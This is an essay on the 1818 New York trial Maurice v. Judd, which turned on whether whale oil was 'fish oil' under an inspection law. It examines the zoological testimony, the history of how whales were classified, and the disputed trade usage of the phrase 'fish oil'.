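# Is a Whale a Fish? Maurice v. Judd (1818) and the Conflict between Everyday and Scientific Categories

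## The oil inspection law and the lawsuit

*Maurice v. Judd* was a lawsuit over three casks of oil, heard in New York City on 30 and 31 December 1818. The jury had to decide whether oil from whales counted as "fish oil" under a nine-month-old state law. Lawyers and witnesses treated this as the larger question of whether a whale is a fish, and newspapers from Maine to Arkansas reported the argument, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly. The jury found for the inspector who had sued, and the legislature soon narrowed the law to fish-liver oil.

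In 1818, people burned oil from sea animals in lamps, mill owners greased machinery with it, and leather workers rubbed it into hides to keep them supple. Liver oil came from cod and similar fish. Whale oil came from blubber, the thick fat under a whale's skin, which crews cut into strips and boiled down in iron pots. Spermaceti oil came only from sperm whales. It cost more than ordinary whale oil and burned more cleanly, and candle makers used the wax that came with it.

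All of these oils travelled in closed wooden casks, and buyers complained of finding water and sediment inside. Rendering animal tissue into oil can leave water and scraps of flesh behind. Both sink in oil, so a buyer who sampled a cask from the top could miss them and pay the price of oil for a few gallons of dirty water. He would discover this only when the cask was nearly empty. Tanners, who bought a great deal of oil, wanted an official to inspect the casks before they bought.

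### The act of 31 March 1818

The legislature responded with an inspection law, the act of 31 March 1818. It provided for inspectors in New York City and in Albany and Troy, up the Hudson River. An inspector had to gauge each cask (measure its contents), examine the oil and brand the cask. The fee was 20 cents a cask, of which the buyer paid half. The penalty for an uninspected cask was $25, which went to whoever sued for it. Legislatures of the period often enforced their laws this way, by giving private people a reason to sue.

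The dispute arose because the act's title refers to "fish oils", while the clause that sets the penalty refers to "any oil". Taken alone, "any oil" would cover linseed oil and olive oil, and it is hard to believe that anyone wanted an inspector of fish oils to check paint shops and grocers. A reader therefore has to narrow the clause, and the obvious way is to apply the word "fish" from the title. But the $25 penalty would then depend on a single word in the title, which the drafters may have chosen only as a convenient label. Another reader could take the breadth of "any oil" as a sign that the legislators had no interest in fine distinctions between sea animals.

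Many descriptions of the case mistakenly call it a tax dispute. D. Graham Burnett is a historian of science at Princeton who wrote *Trying Leviathan* (2007), a history of the trial. In *Cutting the World at Its Joints*, he told Najafi that the statute required fish oil to be "inspected and taxed", and a library catalogue files his book under "Trials (Tax evasion)". Burnett (2009) avoids the mistake in a written summary of the book, which mentions only a formal inspection.

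The 20 cents paid for a service and the $25 went to the person who sued, so neither was revenue for the state. *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, from the Historical Society of the New York Courts, reports that once the legislature had narrowed the law, the inspector resigned because the post was no longer worth enough to him. This also suggests that the fees were his living, not state revenue.

The act's purpose helps show what it covered. Lawmakers seeking revenue could tax whale oil whether it was clean or foul, but lawmakers trying to stop buyers from paying for water would have a reason to include whale oil only if it was also sold with water in it. A reader who is told the act was a tax would have no reason to ask whether whale oil had that problem.

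### The parties and the claim

Samuel Judd, a New York merchant who dealt in spermaceti and other fats and oils, bought three casks of spermaceti oil that no inspector had examined. James Maurice, the city's inspector of fish oils, sued him for three penalties totaling $75. The case came before the Mayor's Court, where Richard Riker presided as Recorder, a city judicial office. John Anthon and William Sampson represented Maurice, and William Price and General Robert Bogardus represented Judd.

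Judd admitted the purchase. According to *All the Fish of the Sea*, Ritvo's review of Burnett's book, Judd argued that spermaceti came from whales, so the casks held no fish oil and the act did not apply to them. The jury therefore only had to decide how to classify the oil.

Popular retellings slightly blur the details of the case. In the interview with Najafi, Burnett says Judd turned the inspector away and jokes that Maurice slapped "the cuffs on him", but Maurice brought a civil claim for money. The Baltimore Patriot of 1 January 1819, which the Headliners Foundation reprints in *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), described Judd as the seller of the casks and the penalty as one for selling. Judd was the buyer, and since Maurice won, the penalty must have applied to buyers too.

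Inspecting the three casks would have cost 60 cents, and Judd's half was 30 cents, yet the two sides hired four lawyers and called a series of witnesses. Burnett told Najafi that the suit was "a formal test case" between two powerful commercial groups in the city. Ritvo, drawing on the book, identifies them as the sellers of spermaceti and their customers, who were often the owners of large tanneries and wanted the oil regulated.

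The arithmetic alone does not prove this, because a man facing a $75 claim has reason enough to defend himself. The whale oil dealers' lobbying after the verdict is better evidence. The Princeton Alumni Weekly notes that they lobbied the legislature to exempt their product, and people do not usually go to that trouble over one merchant's three casks. For a dealer who handled hundreds of casks a year, inspection meant a recurring fee, a delay before each sale and an official record of whatever lay at the bottom of each cask.

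Maurice had money at stake as well. The $75 equaled the fees for inspecting 375 casks, and if the act covered whale oil, he would have far more oil to inspect for as long as he held the post. Both parties therefore had a financial reason to want a particular answer about the whale, and neither needed to care about zoology.

### Three questions in one

The claim against Judd raised three questions, and the trial ran them together:

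- Is a whale a fish?
- Is whale oil "fish oil"?
- Did the legislature mean the act to cover whale oil?

The shift from one question to another was immediately visible in the Baltimore Patriot, which told its readers that the court had to decide whether whale oil is fish oil, "or, in other words, whether a Whale is a Fish". These are different questions. Peanut butter contains no butter, and the name misleads nobody. Similarly, merchants could have used "fish oil" for any oil from the sea while knowing that whales have lungs. Someone might also call a whale a fish in conversation but use "fish oil" on a price list only for cod liver oil.

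What the legislature meant is a separate question. Legislators may have used the phrase "fish oil" as merchants, their neighbours or zoologists did. Many of them may never have thought about whales. If so, they had no intention about whale oil, and a court has to ask instead what harm the act was meant to prevent (lawyers call this the mischief) and whether whale oil caused it. That calls for evidence such as a tanner's complaints about dirty casks, whereas dissection only helps establish what kind of animal a whale is.

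Both sides had something to gain from treating the questions about the animal, the word "fish" and the oil as one. Judd's best witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, the most prominent American naturalist of the day, but his evidence about the animal would decide the case only if the statute used the word as zoologists did. Maurice's lawyers could rely on most people calling a whale a fish, and let the jurors think of the oil the same way. The Historical Society of the New York Courts states the issue more exactly, as whether a whale was a fish within the meaning of the law, but even this question is about an animal, while the act regulated an oil.

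A *folk category* is a grouping that people use in everyday life or work, such as "fish" for animals that live in the sea. The New-Hampshire Gazette of 2 February 1819, which Cow Hampshire quotes in *1819 New Hampshire*, said it was common sense to count the whale as a fish because "it is not a beast or a bird". This reasoning relies on an old and useful scheme that divides animals into those of the land, the air and the water.

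A *scientific category* is a grouping that researchers use because it supports explanation and prediction. Someone who knows that a whale is a mammal can predict, without dissecting one, that it has lungs, that the females produce milk, and that the flipper contains bones arranged like those of a hand. The category "animal that lives in the sea" doesn't support these predictions, but it is more useful for some purposes, because knowing that an animal belongs to it helps people work out where to look and that they will need a boat.

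The *extension* of a word is everything to which the word correctly applies. Whales are in the extension of "fish" if the word names the folk category, but not if it names the zoologists' category. Two people can therefore agree about the whale's lungs, blood and tail and still disagree about whether it is a fish, because they disagree about the word. But someone who believes that a whale breathes water is wrong about the animal, however "fish" is defined. Much of the difficulty in reading the trial is telling whether a disagreement is about the word or the animal, since the witnesses seldom said.

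### Sampson's report and Burnett's history

The main primary source is a pamphlet by William Sampson, one of the two lawyers on the winning side. It went on sale in the summer of 1819, about half a year after the trial, with the words "an accurate report" in its title. Sampson was an exiled Irish radical and a celebrated courtroom speaker. Burnett told Najafi that he was probably the most gifted lawyer in the country. Sampson wrote the pamphlet partly as comedy, mostly at the expense of the learned witness who testified against his client.

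Sampson's report should be read with some care, but it is not worthless. Sampson is most believable where he prints evidence that hurt his own side. He had no motive to invent an eminent naturalist who swore that a whale is not a fish, or the oil merchants who supported Judd. Newspaper accounts published months before his pamphlet also support its main points. The Baltimore Patriot reported the inspector, the three casks, and Dr Mitchill's sworn testimony, "speaking as a man of Science", that a whale is not a fish. The New-Hampshire Gazette dismissed the whole argument as absurd and took the winning side, but it also reported that most of the opinions in court were that a whale is not a fish.

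Sampson deserves less trust on his own speeches, which he had months to polish, and on how his exchanges with Mitchill sounded in the room. Burnett, as quoted in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, writes that Mitchill left the court "a laughingstock". Some of the ridicule was certainly real. Benjamin Cohen, who discusses the book alongside Burnett and other scholars, points to lampoons of Mitchill that circulated at the time. It is much harder to tell how much of the laughter Mitchill's answers provoked and how much Sampson added when he wrote his account. Later summaries are little help. The Historical Society of the New York Courts, for instance, names Sampson's pamphlet as its source, so its agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

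Burnett's *Trying Leviathan* draws on much more than Sampson. Burnett came across the trial while looking for Herman Melville's sources for the whale lore in *Moby-Dick*, and went on to read whalers' logbooks and trace the whale bones on show in New York at the time. He asks who was in a position to know what a whale is, rather than what a whale is. The central chapters cover, in turn, ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen, and the merchants and manufacturers who dealt in whale products. Burnett argues that each group had a plausible account of the animal that fitted its occupation.

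Burnett's book is strong on the interests behind the suit and on the standing of science in a young democracy, which he calls the larger issue at stake. But Ritvo observes that conflicts between experts and laymen are often about a word that has both a technical and an everyday meaning, especially "fish", and that Burnett does not address this directly until the epilogue.

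## The anatomical evidence against calling a whale a fish

Judd's lawyers called only one naturalist, Samuel Latham Mitchill, and the scientific side of the defence depended on him. Mitchill was a physician who was also active in politics and in most of the sciences of his day. Dann (2015), in *Dr Mitchill and the Mathematical Tetrodon*, describes him as one of the most common sights in lower Manhattan, wearing a blue coat and buckled shoes. Burnett told Najafi that Mitchill was a published ichthyologist (a zoologist who studies fishes), which made him a sensible choice to testify that whales were not fish.

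Before Mitchill testified, John Anthon opened for Maurice by telling the jurors to read the statute by "common and popular usage" and not by the learned opinions of naturalists, in a passage quoted in Lateral Magazine's *When Whales Were Fish*. But Sampson also attacked the zoology, first when he cross-examined Mitchill and again in his closing speech.

### The characters Mitchill gave

Naturalists use the word *character* for any feature that helps them sort one kind of animal from another. In Sampson's report, Mitchill goes through a list of characters, some of which are much better evidence than others.

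A whale differs from a fish in its lungs, heart and blood, and these differences are connected. A whale has lungs and must surface to breathe air, while a fish takes oxygen from the water that passes over its gills. A fish's heart has one ventricle, the chamber that does the main pumping. It pushes blood through the gills and then around the body in a single loop, and the blood loses much of its pressure in the fine vessels of the gills. A whale's heart has two ventricles. One pumps blood to the lungs, and the other pumps the returning blood to the rest of the body at high pressure. This supplies oxygen fast enough to keep a whale's large body and its blood warm in a cold sea, while the blood of most fish is about as cold as the water around them.

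Mitchill also said that whales bear live young and suckle them. Suckling is the stronger evidence that they are not fish, because no fish has milk glands. Some fish do bear live young, and Sampson made use of this.

The tail is the easiest anatomical difference to check because it requires no dissection. A whale's tail lies flat and beats up and down, whereas a fish's tail stands upright and beats from side to side. But someone can accept this difference and still call a whale a fish. Burnett pointed out to Najafi that Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, defines the whale as a spouting fish with a horizontal tail.

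A whale's flipper looks like a fin and serves some of the same purposes, but it contains the bones of an upper arm, a forearm, a wrist and fingers, whereas a fish's fin is a fan of thin rays. Swimming does not obviously require finger joints, so the flipper's use does not explain why it resembles a hand. An anatomist could reasonably conclude that the flipper is more like an arm and resembles a fin only superficially.

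The last character on Mitchill's list was the liver. A cod's liver is full of fat and breaks down into oil, whereas a whale's liver rots, because the whale stores its fat in the blubber. This is the only item on the list that concerns oil. It is poor zoology, since herring and salmon keep much of their fat in their flesh, and nobody would stop calling them fish because of it.

Mitchill had some support from Captain Preserved Fish (his real name), a whaling master who listed several of the same traits and cited an encyclopedia. He would have seen whales come up to breathe and felt their warm blood, so he was a good witness on those points. But he may only have been repeating what naturalists had written in the encyclopedia about whether whales belong with the fishes or the beasts. Burnett told Najafi that the captain was proud of reading it, and that the other whaleman who testified flatly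 disagreed with him. The captain's evidence therefore helps confirm Mitchill's facts but adds much less support for his classification.

### Old facts and a new ranking

Almost none of this was new in 1818. Romero (2012), in *When Whales Became Mammals*, traces the main facts to Aristotle, who studied sea animals on the island of Lesbos in the fourth century BCE. Aristotle wrote that whales and dolphins have lungs, bear live young and feed them on milk. He also reported that dolphins had been seen asleep with their snouts above the water, snoring. In the first century, the Roman encyclopedist Pliny the Elder repeated that whales have no gills and suckle their young.

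Aristotle knew that whales had mammalian characters, but he had no group of mammals to put them in. His nearest equivalent was the live-bearing quadrupeds, which excluded whales because they do not have four feet. He gave whales and dolphins a group of their own and, because they have no legs, ranked it below the reptiles. Romero notes that he still called them fishes in places, despite listing the reasons why they are not. The palaeontologist Thewissen therefore goes too far in *Walking with Whales* when he says that scientists "ever since Aristotle have known that whales and dolphins were mammals".

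Pliny arranged animals by where they live, so he put whales in the book on aquatic creatures. He used the word "monster" for anything large in the water, including tuna.

The work of Pierre Belon, a French physician, shows even more clearly that anatomy alone could not settle whether whales were fish. In the middle of the sixteenth century he dissected dolphins and porpoises that Normandy fishermen had sent to the Paris fish market. Romero reports that he found lungs, milk glands and a placenta, and hair on the upper lip of the fetus. Belon wrote that, apart from the hind limbs, the animals followed the plan of the human body. He still classed them as fish, because he counted anything that lived in the water as a fish, including crocodiles, turtles and the hippopotamus. Further dissection could not have changed his answer, because it did not depend on anatomy. The English physician Edward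 Wotton, who published a year after Belon's first book, also classed whales as fish because they live in water.

The English naturalists Francis Willughby and John Ray produced a large history of fishes in the late seventeenth century. According to the science blog Evolving Thoughts, Ray recognised that whales were in effect quadrupeds without hair or limbs. But van Trijp (2018), a historian of fish books, points out that Ray and Willughby's definition of a fish also fitted the whale. Ray tried to define fishes by their external features, and a whale looks much like a fish.

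The Swedish naturalist Peter Artedi tried to bring better order to the study of fishes by counting parts such as fin rays and sorting fishes into ranked groups by their shared characters. *Captured on paper* (van Trijp, 2021) describes how he kept whales as one order of fishes. Artedi knew that whales have lungs, but he widened the definition of fishes rather than exclude them, stating that most fishes breathe through gills but that some can breathe through lungs.

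Carl Linnaeus published his friend Artedi's book in 1738, three years after Artedi's death. Linnaeus at first followed Artedi's arrangement of the fishes, but in 1758, in the tenth edition of his *Systema naturae*, he moved whales from the fishes to the mammals. His reasons included their warm, two-chambered heart, lungs, movable eyelids, hollow ears and milk. Aristotle and Belon had already reported several of these features.

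Linnaeus now sorted animals first by heart and blood. Mammals and birds had two ventricles and warm blood, while amphibians and fishes had one ventricle and cold blood. Whales therefore couldn't be classed with fishes in his system, though they almost had to be in Belon's, which started with habitat.

Georges Cuvier, the leading anatomist in Paris, gave a fuller reason for ranking internal structure above outward form. He held that an animal's organs have to work together, so an anatomist who knows one can infer a good deal about the others. An anatomist can infer much more from a heart with two ventricles than from a streamlined body, because a cod and a dolphin both need a streamlined body to swim. Burnett told Najafi that moving whales from the fishes to the mammals was the triumph of this kind of anatomy.

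The change was incomplete in New York. Burnett found that one of the city's public collections filed its whale bones under "miscellaneous", next to a ten-pound hairball from a hog's bowels.

Romero calls the long delay "intellectual inertia" and asks why so many naturalists misplaced whales despite having the evidence. The criticism seems fair to Wotton, who did little original work on whales. It is less fair to Belon, because it assumes he was trying and failing to do what Linnaeus later did. Belon's book was about animals that live in water, so a hippopotamus belongs in it. Between Belon and Cuvier, naturalists came to want groupings from which they could infer parts of an animal they had not yet seen, and for that purpose whales belong with the mammals.

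Mitchill therefore presented the court with a decision his profession had made, rather than a discovery about whales. The profession had decided that lungs and milk matter more in classifying an animal than whether it lives in the sea. It had good reasons, but dissecting a whale does not reveal them, and a lawyer was entitled to ask for them.

### Sampson's attack on the systems

Sampson asked for them mostly through jokes. The closing speech he printed may be more polished than the one the jury heard, but polishing would not have made a bad argument good, so we can judge the objections on their merits.

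His counterexample to the argument from live birth was the dogfish, a small shark whose eggs hatch inside the female before she gives birth. If bearing live young shows that a whale is not a fish, then a dogfish is not a fish either. He was right that live birth alone is not a sufficient test. Aristotle had already listed the cartilaginous fishes, the group that includes sharks, among the live-bearers, along with horses and dolphins.

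But a dogfish has gills, cold blood, a single ventricle and an upright tail, and it gives no milk. Mitchill could have dropped live birth from his list and still separated the whale from the dogfish by every other character. He needed several characters because almost any single one has exceptions. In the 1830s, for example, naturalists described lungfish, which have lungs as well as gills. Artedi had therefore been right that some fish can use lungs, though wrong about which ones.

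Sampson also used the manatee, a slow, plant-eating animal of warm coasts and rivers, which naturalists disagreed about how to classify. Linnaeus put it in the same order as the elephant and the sloth, and Cuvier put it with the whales. This does show that naturalists were guessing about some of the finer divisions. But Linnaeus and Cuvier both counted the manatee as a mammal, so their disagreement gives no reason to place it outside the mammals.

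Sampson got a bigger laugh when he pointed out that a system of nature classed the kraken with the worms. The kraken was a sea monster of Scandinavian stories, supposedly large enough for sailors to mistake for an island. Part of the joke comes from the word "worms", which Linnaeus used for a huge class of soft-bodied animals that included squid and cuttlefish. A giant squid-like animal would belong in that class if it existed.

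It also contains a fair criticism, that naturalists sometimes classified animals they had never seen. Artedi had listed the siren, or mermaid, as a genus next to the whales, though he said he would rather not judge, having never examined one, and wished that a true ichthyologist could. But people could examine whales. Burnett describes showmen of the period mooring dead whales off Wall Street and charging 25 cents for a look. Linnaeus's error about the kraken shows that he was sometimes credulous, but it doesn't affect what anatomists found inside whales.

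Sampson's more general charge was that systematists (naturalists who design classifications) disagree with one another, so a jury should not rely on any of them. This argument is stronger than the one about the kraken. Whewell, a Cambridge historian and philosopher of science, notes that Cuvier disapproved of most of the changes Linnaeus made to the fishes in 1758. One of these changes moved sharks and rays from the fishes to the amphibians, and later naturalists moved them back. Linnaeus's removal of whales from the fishes in the same edition lasted, but anyone who relied on that edition would have been wrong about sharks.

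Mitchill replied that systems improve without being abolished. This answers the charge of disagreement, since Cuvier rejected much of Linnaeus's classification of fishes but also placed whales among the mammals. The reply is incomplete, though, because Mitchill was asking the jury to rely on the system in 1818, and his answer gave them no way of knowing which parts of it the next improvement would change.

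Anatomy provides partial evidence for grouping whales with mammals rather than fishes. Lungs, a heart with two ventricles and warm blood work together, so they may count as little more than one piece of evidence. Milk is separate evidence, since turtles breathe air but produce no milk. So is hair, which both Aristotle and Belon had noticed on whales or dolphins. Whales therefore resemble other mammals in several ways that do not obviously depend on one another, and these resemblances are unlikely to all be accidents. The case for removing sharks from the fishes was weaker, because sharks have gills, fins, cold blood and a heart with one ventricle, like other fishes.

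The same point counters the mock systems that Sampson offered the jury. He suggested that one might as well class animals by geometry or by the bumps on their skulls. The skull bumps were a joke about phrenology, a fashionable doctrine that claimed to read character from the shape of the head. His serious argument was that nothing in nature determines which feature to sort by, so any feature will produce some kind of system.

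This is true, but the systems are not equally good. If we sort animals by whether their outline is closer to a circle or a triangle, knowing an animal's group lets us predict only its rough shape. If we know that an animal gives milk, we can predict that it has lungs and warm blood, and how many ventricles its heart has. Sampson's invented systems would fail almost at once if we tested them on such predictions. Cuvier's classification could also have failed, but its predictions about whales were correct.

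Maurice's lawyers also tried to frighten the jury about the consequences of reclassifying the whale. Burnett told Najafi that one of them asked what would stop the naturalists, if the court let them remove the whale from the fishes, from bringing in an orangutan and claiming that it should vote. The new systems of classification placed the orangutan close to humans. New Yorkers were then arguing about whether free Black men should vote, and Burnett reads the remark as a barely disguised reference to that dispute. He thinks the main worry about the whale was what the new grouping implied for people, since "mammal" put humans in the same category as beasts that the older word "quadruped" had kept separate from them.

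The orangutan argument has no bearing on whether a whale is a fish. It also assumes that an animal's zoological group decides how the law must treat it, an assumption Maurice's own side rejected. If a legislature can call a whale a fish for oil inspection whatever naturalists think, it can also decide who votes without consulting them.

Burnett adds that Sampson claimed a special power for courts in a democracy, arguing that all knowledge should have to survive a jury trial, though Burnett is unsure whether Sampson meant it. The claim is partly sound, because a jury that has to rely on an expert should see an opposing lawyer question him. But a jury's authority to decide what a word in a statute covers does not extend to deciding whether a whale has lungs.

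That leaves Sampson's demand to know what the new grouping is good for. An anatomist can use it to make predictions, but its use to an oil inspector is much harder to identify. Nothing on Mitchill's list, not even the rotting liver, would help Maurice judge whether a cask had water at the bottom. Sampson's objection counts against using Mitchill's classification to interpret an inspection law, even if the whale is a mammal. It affects the case more than anything else he said about the systems.

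### Mitchill's concession and the whale of 1820

Under cross-examination, Mitchill conceded that most English speakers call whales, crabs and clams fish, which hurt Judd's case more than the point about the dogfish. According to Burnett's account to Najafi, the lawyer noted that Mitchill had spoken of fishermen, artisans and men of science, and asked whether he had ever thought of consulting the far larger number of people who belong to none of these groups.

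The concession helps Sampson's client, but it is easy to believe. English speakers still say "shellfish", and Mitchill could hardly have denied in front of a room full of New Yorkers that they talked this way.

The crabs and clams damage the anatomical argument because they are even less like a cod than a whale is. A clam has no backbone, fins or head. If the folk category includes clams, then membership doesn't depend on hearts or gills, and no list of the whale's organs could show that ordinary speakers were wrong to include it. Mitchill's evidence established what zoologists meant by "fish", but not what people meant by "fish oil". After his concession, Judd needed some other reason to think that the legislature had used the word in the zoologists' sense.

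Mitchill did not change his mind about the zoology after the verdict. In May 1820, almost seventeen months later, whalemen killed a right whale a few leagues from Sandy Hook, at the entrance to New York harbour, and G. C. Langdon put the carcass on show. Mitchill went to see it and wrote Langdon a letter, which the Baltimore Patriot printed and the Headliners Foundation has transcribed. He called the exhibition an excellent opportunity to settle the question "lately agitated in New-York and Albany".

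He told visitors that the whale has no external ear but has a plain passage for sound, like a seal's. It has eyelids as distinct as those of a cow or a horse, and "any person may satisfy himself" of this. The flipper contains a shoulder blade, an arm, a wrist and an imperfect hand, all under one covering of skin, like a man's hand in a mitten. Linnaeus had included the ear and the eyelids among his reasons for separating whales from fish in 1758.

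The letter makes two weak claims, though neither affects its argument from the arm bones. Mitchill wrote that fish can never close their eyes, but some sharks can draw a membrane across theirs. He also accepted a captain's story that the whale had been rooting up clams from the sand, and suggested that such whales probably came near the coast for this reason. The story is almost certainly wrong, because right whales feed on tiny crustaceans, which they strain from the water through long plates in their mouths.

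The letter was also good publicity for Langdon, who was exhibiting the dead whale. Mitchill assured readers that the lime, charcoal and cool weather had kept the carcass from becoming a danger to health.

The exhibition taught anatomy better than the trial did. Visitors could look at the eyelids for themselves, whereas the jurors had to choose between Mitchill's testimony and Sampson's jokes. Mitchill believed that what the visitors saw would "put the question forever at rest". It could settle the question for a visitor who thought a whale had the same anatomy as a cod, but not for one who called a whale a fish because it lived in the sea.

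## What merchants, whalemen and tanners meant by fish oil

After Mitchill conceded that most people call a whale a fish, Judd needed witnesses who distinguished whale oil from fish oil for reasons unrelated to zoology. Seven practical men did so, testifying that "fish oil" did not include whale oil, but seven others testified that it did.

Summaries of the trial often leave out the first seven. The Historical Society of the New York Courts reports Maurice's evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, but mentions only Mitchill on the other side. This makes the trial look like a contest between science and common speech. The anthropologist E. N. Anderson, in his review of *Trying Leviathan*, writes that Sampson brought in "countless people" to say that almost everyone knew a whale was a fish, but the practical men were evenly divided on the phrase in the statute.

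| | Kept whale oil apart from fish oil | Counted whale oil as fish oil |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Russell, Fish, Hazard, Comstock, Chase, Hall, Duncan | Reeves, Lee, Lorillard, Corse, Brooks, McCormick, Van Ostrand |
| Typical trade | Selling whale oil | Leather |
| Typical region | New England whaling ports | New York |
| Typical stake | Avoiding inspection | Having casks inspected |

The lower rows give the general pattern, which some of the men do not fit. Sampson's report is also inconsistent about which side called one of the witnesses, so it is safer to sort them by their answers than by side. Lawyers pick witnesses for the answers they expect, so an even split among the witnesses does not mean that the city's oil trade was evenly divided. The split does show that experienced men could do business in the same city without agreeing on what "fish oil" covered.

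### Money or geography

The court heard two explanations for the disagreement. One was that the sellers and buyers of oil each swore to the meaning that suited their business. The other was that men from the New England whaling ports used "fish oil" in the narrow sense, while New Yorkers did not.

Most of the witnesses fit both explanations, so it is hard to choose between them. Preserved Fish, for example, was born in Rhode Island and commanded a whaleship before he became a merchant in New York and sold whale oil. His narrow use of "fish oil" could have come from his upbringing, his years at sea or his business. To separate the explanations, we need witnesses whose origins would predict one use of the phrase and whose financial interests would predict another.

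Gideon Lee, a tanner, was according to Anderson the first to push for the inspection law, so he had a clear stake in a broad reading of it. But he was born in Amherst, Massachusetts, and he did not keep whale oil apart from fish oil, as he should have if all New Englanders did. This counts against a simple division between New England and New York. It counts much less against the version limited to whaling ports, because Amherst is well inland and a boy there would have had little reason to learn how oil merchants talked.

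Money does not easily explain James Reeves's testimony. He was a whaleman, and whaling crews were paid a share of the voyage's proceeds, so he had no obvious reason to want a new charge on whale oil. Yet he counted whale oil as fish oil. Burnett told Najafi that the second of the two whalemen at the trial, who must be Reeves, said that men in the industry had always talked of whales as fish. Cyrus Patell, a literary scholar who responded to Burnett, quotes a British encyclopedia of the 1830s and 1840s that supports this account. It describes announcements that one whaleship had come home with three fish and another with four.

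The buyers' motive is also not entirely clear, because the sources disagree about which oils tanners used. Ritvo, in *All the Fish of the Sea*, describes the owners of large tanneries as customers of the spermaceti sellers, while Anderson says tanners used a great deal of fish oil but not usually whale oil. Anderson's account is more plausible for the oil in Judd's casks. Lee testified that sperm oil was the most expensive of the oils, and tanners, who rubbed oil into hides by the barrel, had little reason to pay for the best lamp oil.

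Even if tanners bought little whale oil, they may have wanted the law to cover it to prevent evasion. If the act exempted whale oil, a dealer could claim that a foul cask of liver oil held whale oil and refuse to let the inspector open it. This is a guess about the tanners' reasoning.

Sperm oil was a good test case for the dealers because it was the whale product least like the cheap oil from cod livers. But if the act covered even sperm oil, they could hardly argue that it left out the more common kinds of whale oil.

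Burnett writes that the oil men who testified alongside Mitchill "were not really New Yorkers", and he told Najafi that the difference between Massachusetts and New York ultimately decided the controversy. That difference may well explain why the jurors preferred one set of witnesses, but it is a weaker reason to think those witnesses were right about what "fish oil" meant. Although a New York law has to make sense to New Yorkers, the act regulated a trade in which New Englanders did much of the selling, so their vocabulary was part of the New York market's.

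Neither explanation requires anyone to have lied. People tend to have separate names for things they must handle separately. A dealer had to keep the oils apart every day, because he would lose money if he sent sperm oil to a customer expecting liver oil, and lose the customer if he made the opposite mistake. A tanner who wanted something greasy and cheap could treat all the oils as the same. On this view, the witnesses disagreed because they did different work, and their financial interests matched how they used the term because both came from that work.

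It would also explain why the merchants reached Mitchill's conclusion without sharing his reasons. They cared about price and use, and their divisions did not match his. A sperm whale and a right whale are both whales to a zoologist, but their oils sold at different prices for different purposes. Chemists later found that sperm oil is largely liquid wax, whereas right whale oil is a true fat, like cod-liver oil. By that measure, ordinary whale oil is more like fish oil than like the sperm oil in Judd's casks. A merchant could have good reasons to keep sperm oil apart from cod oil without having an opinion about what kind of animal either came from.

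### The order for fish oil

The merchants' best argument was that a dealer would never send whale oil to a customer who wrote asking for fish oil. They took this to show that whale oil was not fish oil.

The merchants' testimony is good evidence of what the trade meant by "fish oil." A dealer who misread an order had to take the oil back or lower his price, so merchants had to learn what their customers meant to stay in business. They could report that meaning without a theory of language.

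But Lee's answers show that their conclusion doesn't follow. Lee thought that "fish oil" included whale oil. He said he would fill an order for fish oil with the cheapest, and he agreed that sperm oil was the most expensive. He would therefore have sent the same oil as the merchants, even though he disagreed with them about what the phrase covered. So how they would fill an order doesn't show which of them was right.

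Lee's answer is more believable because it was also awkward for his own side. It let Judd's lawyers say that even a tanner would not send whale oil. Witnesses with opposite interests agreed that an unexplained order for fish oil would not bring sperm oil, which makes this the best supported of the fourteen men's claims about usage.

The test shows what a listener assumes by default when an order gives no further detail. A waiter asked for a glass of wine will not bring vintage champagne, even though champagne is wine, because he assumes that a customer who wanted champagne would have asked for it by name. Similarly, "sperm oil" was a well-known name in 1818, so a customer who asked for the vaguer "fish oil" instead gave the dealer good reason to think he wanted something else.

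A word can also come to name both a whole group and one part of it. "Dog" covers both sexes, but breeders use it only for males. "Drink" covers water and tea, but in "he has given up drink" it means only alcohol. Linguists call such a word an autohyponym, because one of its meanings falls inside another.

"Fish oil" could easily have developed in this way. Suppose that everyone in a port first uses the phrase for all oil from the sea. Sperm oil and whale oil are valuable enough for dealers to ask for them by name, so people say "fish oil" mostly when they mean the cheaper oil that is left. A young clerk who hears only these orders may learn the phrase as the name of the cheaper oil, and he will truthfully say that whale oil is not fish oil. An older man may still use the phrase for all oil from the sea and say, also truthfully, that whale oil is fish oil. If a court asks both men to fill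 an order for fish oil, both will supply the cheaper oil, and the court may not notice that they have learned different meanings.

Whalemen used "whale" in a similarly narrow way. Burnett told Najafi that American whalers of the 1820s and 1830s usually kept the word for species they could profitably hunt, so one could write in his journal of "lots of finbacks and sulphur-bottoms, but no whales". Sulphur-bottoms are blue whales, the largest animals on earth, which were too big and fast for the boats of the time.

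He may be right, but such a journal entry has the same weakness as the merchants' test. The whaleman may have meant only that he had seen no whales worth lowering a boat for, just as someone who finds only flour and salt in the cupboard may say there is no food in the house and still agree that flour is food. To find out whether he excluded finbacks from the word "whale" altogether, we would need to know what he said when nobody was hunting, for instance if a passenger pointed at a finback and asked what kind of whale it was.

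Judd's lawyers needed a question like that about the oil. They could have asked the witnesses to imagine a merchant who sells "all the fish oil in my warehouse" but keeps back his whale oil. If the buyer would have no complaint, "fish oil" excludes whale oil. If the buyer could fairly accuse him of cheating, the phrase covers whale oil, even though someone who ordered fish oil would not normally receive it.

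The warehouse question is closer to the statute than an order is, because the inspection act put a duty on every cask of a kind, while a buyer who orders that kind of oil will accept any suitable cask. People often read general words more broadly in a rule than in a request. A guest who accepts "a drink" at a party expects alcohol, but a library's ban on drinks also covers water.

This partly favours Maurice. We read the library's sign to include water because water damages books. If a sign forbade drivers to have drinks, we would take "drinks" to mean alcohol, even though that sign is also a rule. In each case we choose the sense that fits the harm the rule is meant to prevent, so the merchants' evidence about orders could not settle what the act meant without evidence about what was wrong with the oil.

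The example of the order also helps explain how the two groups did business for so long without noticing that they disagreed. A buyer who wanted whale oil could ask for "whale oil", and a New Bedford captain and a New York tanner would both understand him. Nobody had to decide whether whale oil was a kind of fish oil until the legislature made a $25 penalty depend on the answer.

### Price lists and invoices

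Lee and Lorillard, who both used "fish oil" in the broad sense, produced price lists and invoices to show how the trade used the term in writing. Such papers have an advantage over testimony because merchants usually write them with no lawsuit in mind. For the same reason, a paper from before the act of 31 March 1818 is better evidence than one from the following autumn, when people in the oil business knew that their choice of words could cost someone $25 a cask.

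The two kinds of paper are not equally useful. An invoice describes a particular cask that was sold. If a seller billed a customer for "fish oil" and the cask held whale oil, then at least one dealer used the phrase for whale oil and at least one buyer paid without objecting. That would contradict the claim that nobody in the trade spoke this way, but it would not show that the usage was common, and Lee and Lorillard could choose which of their invoices to bring.

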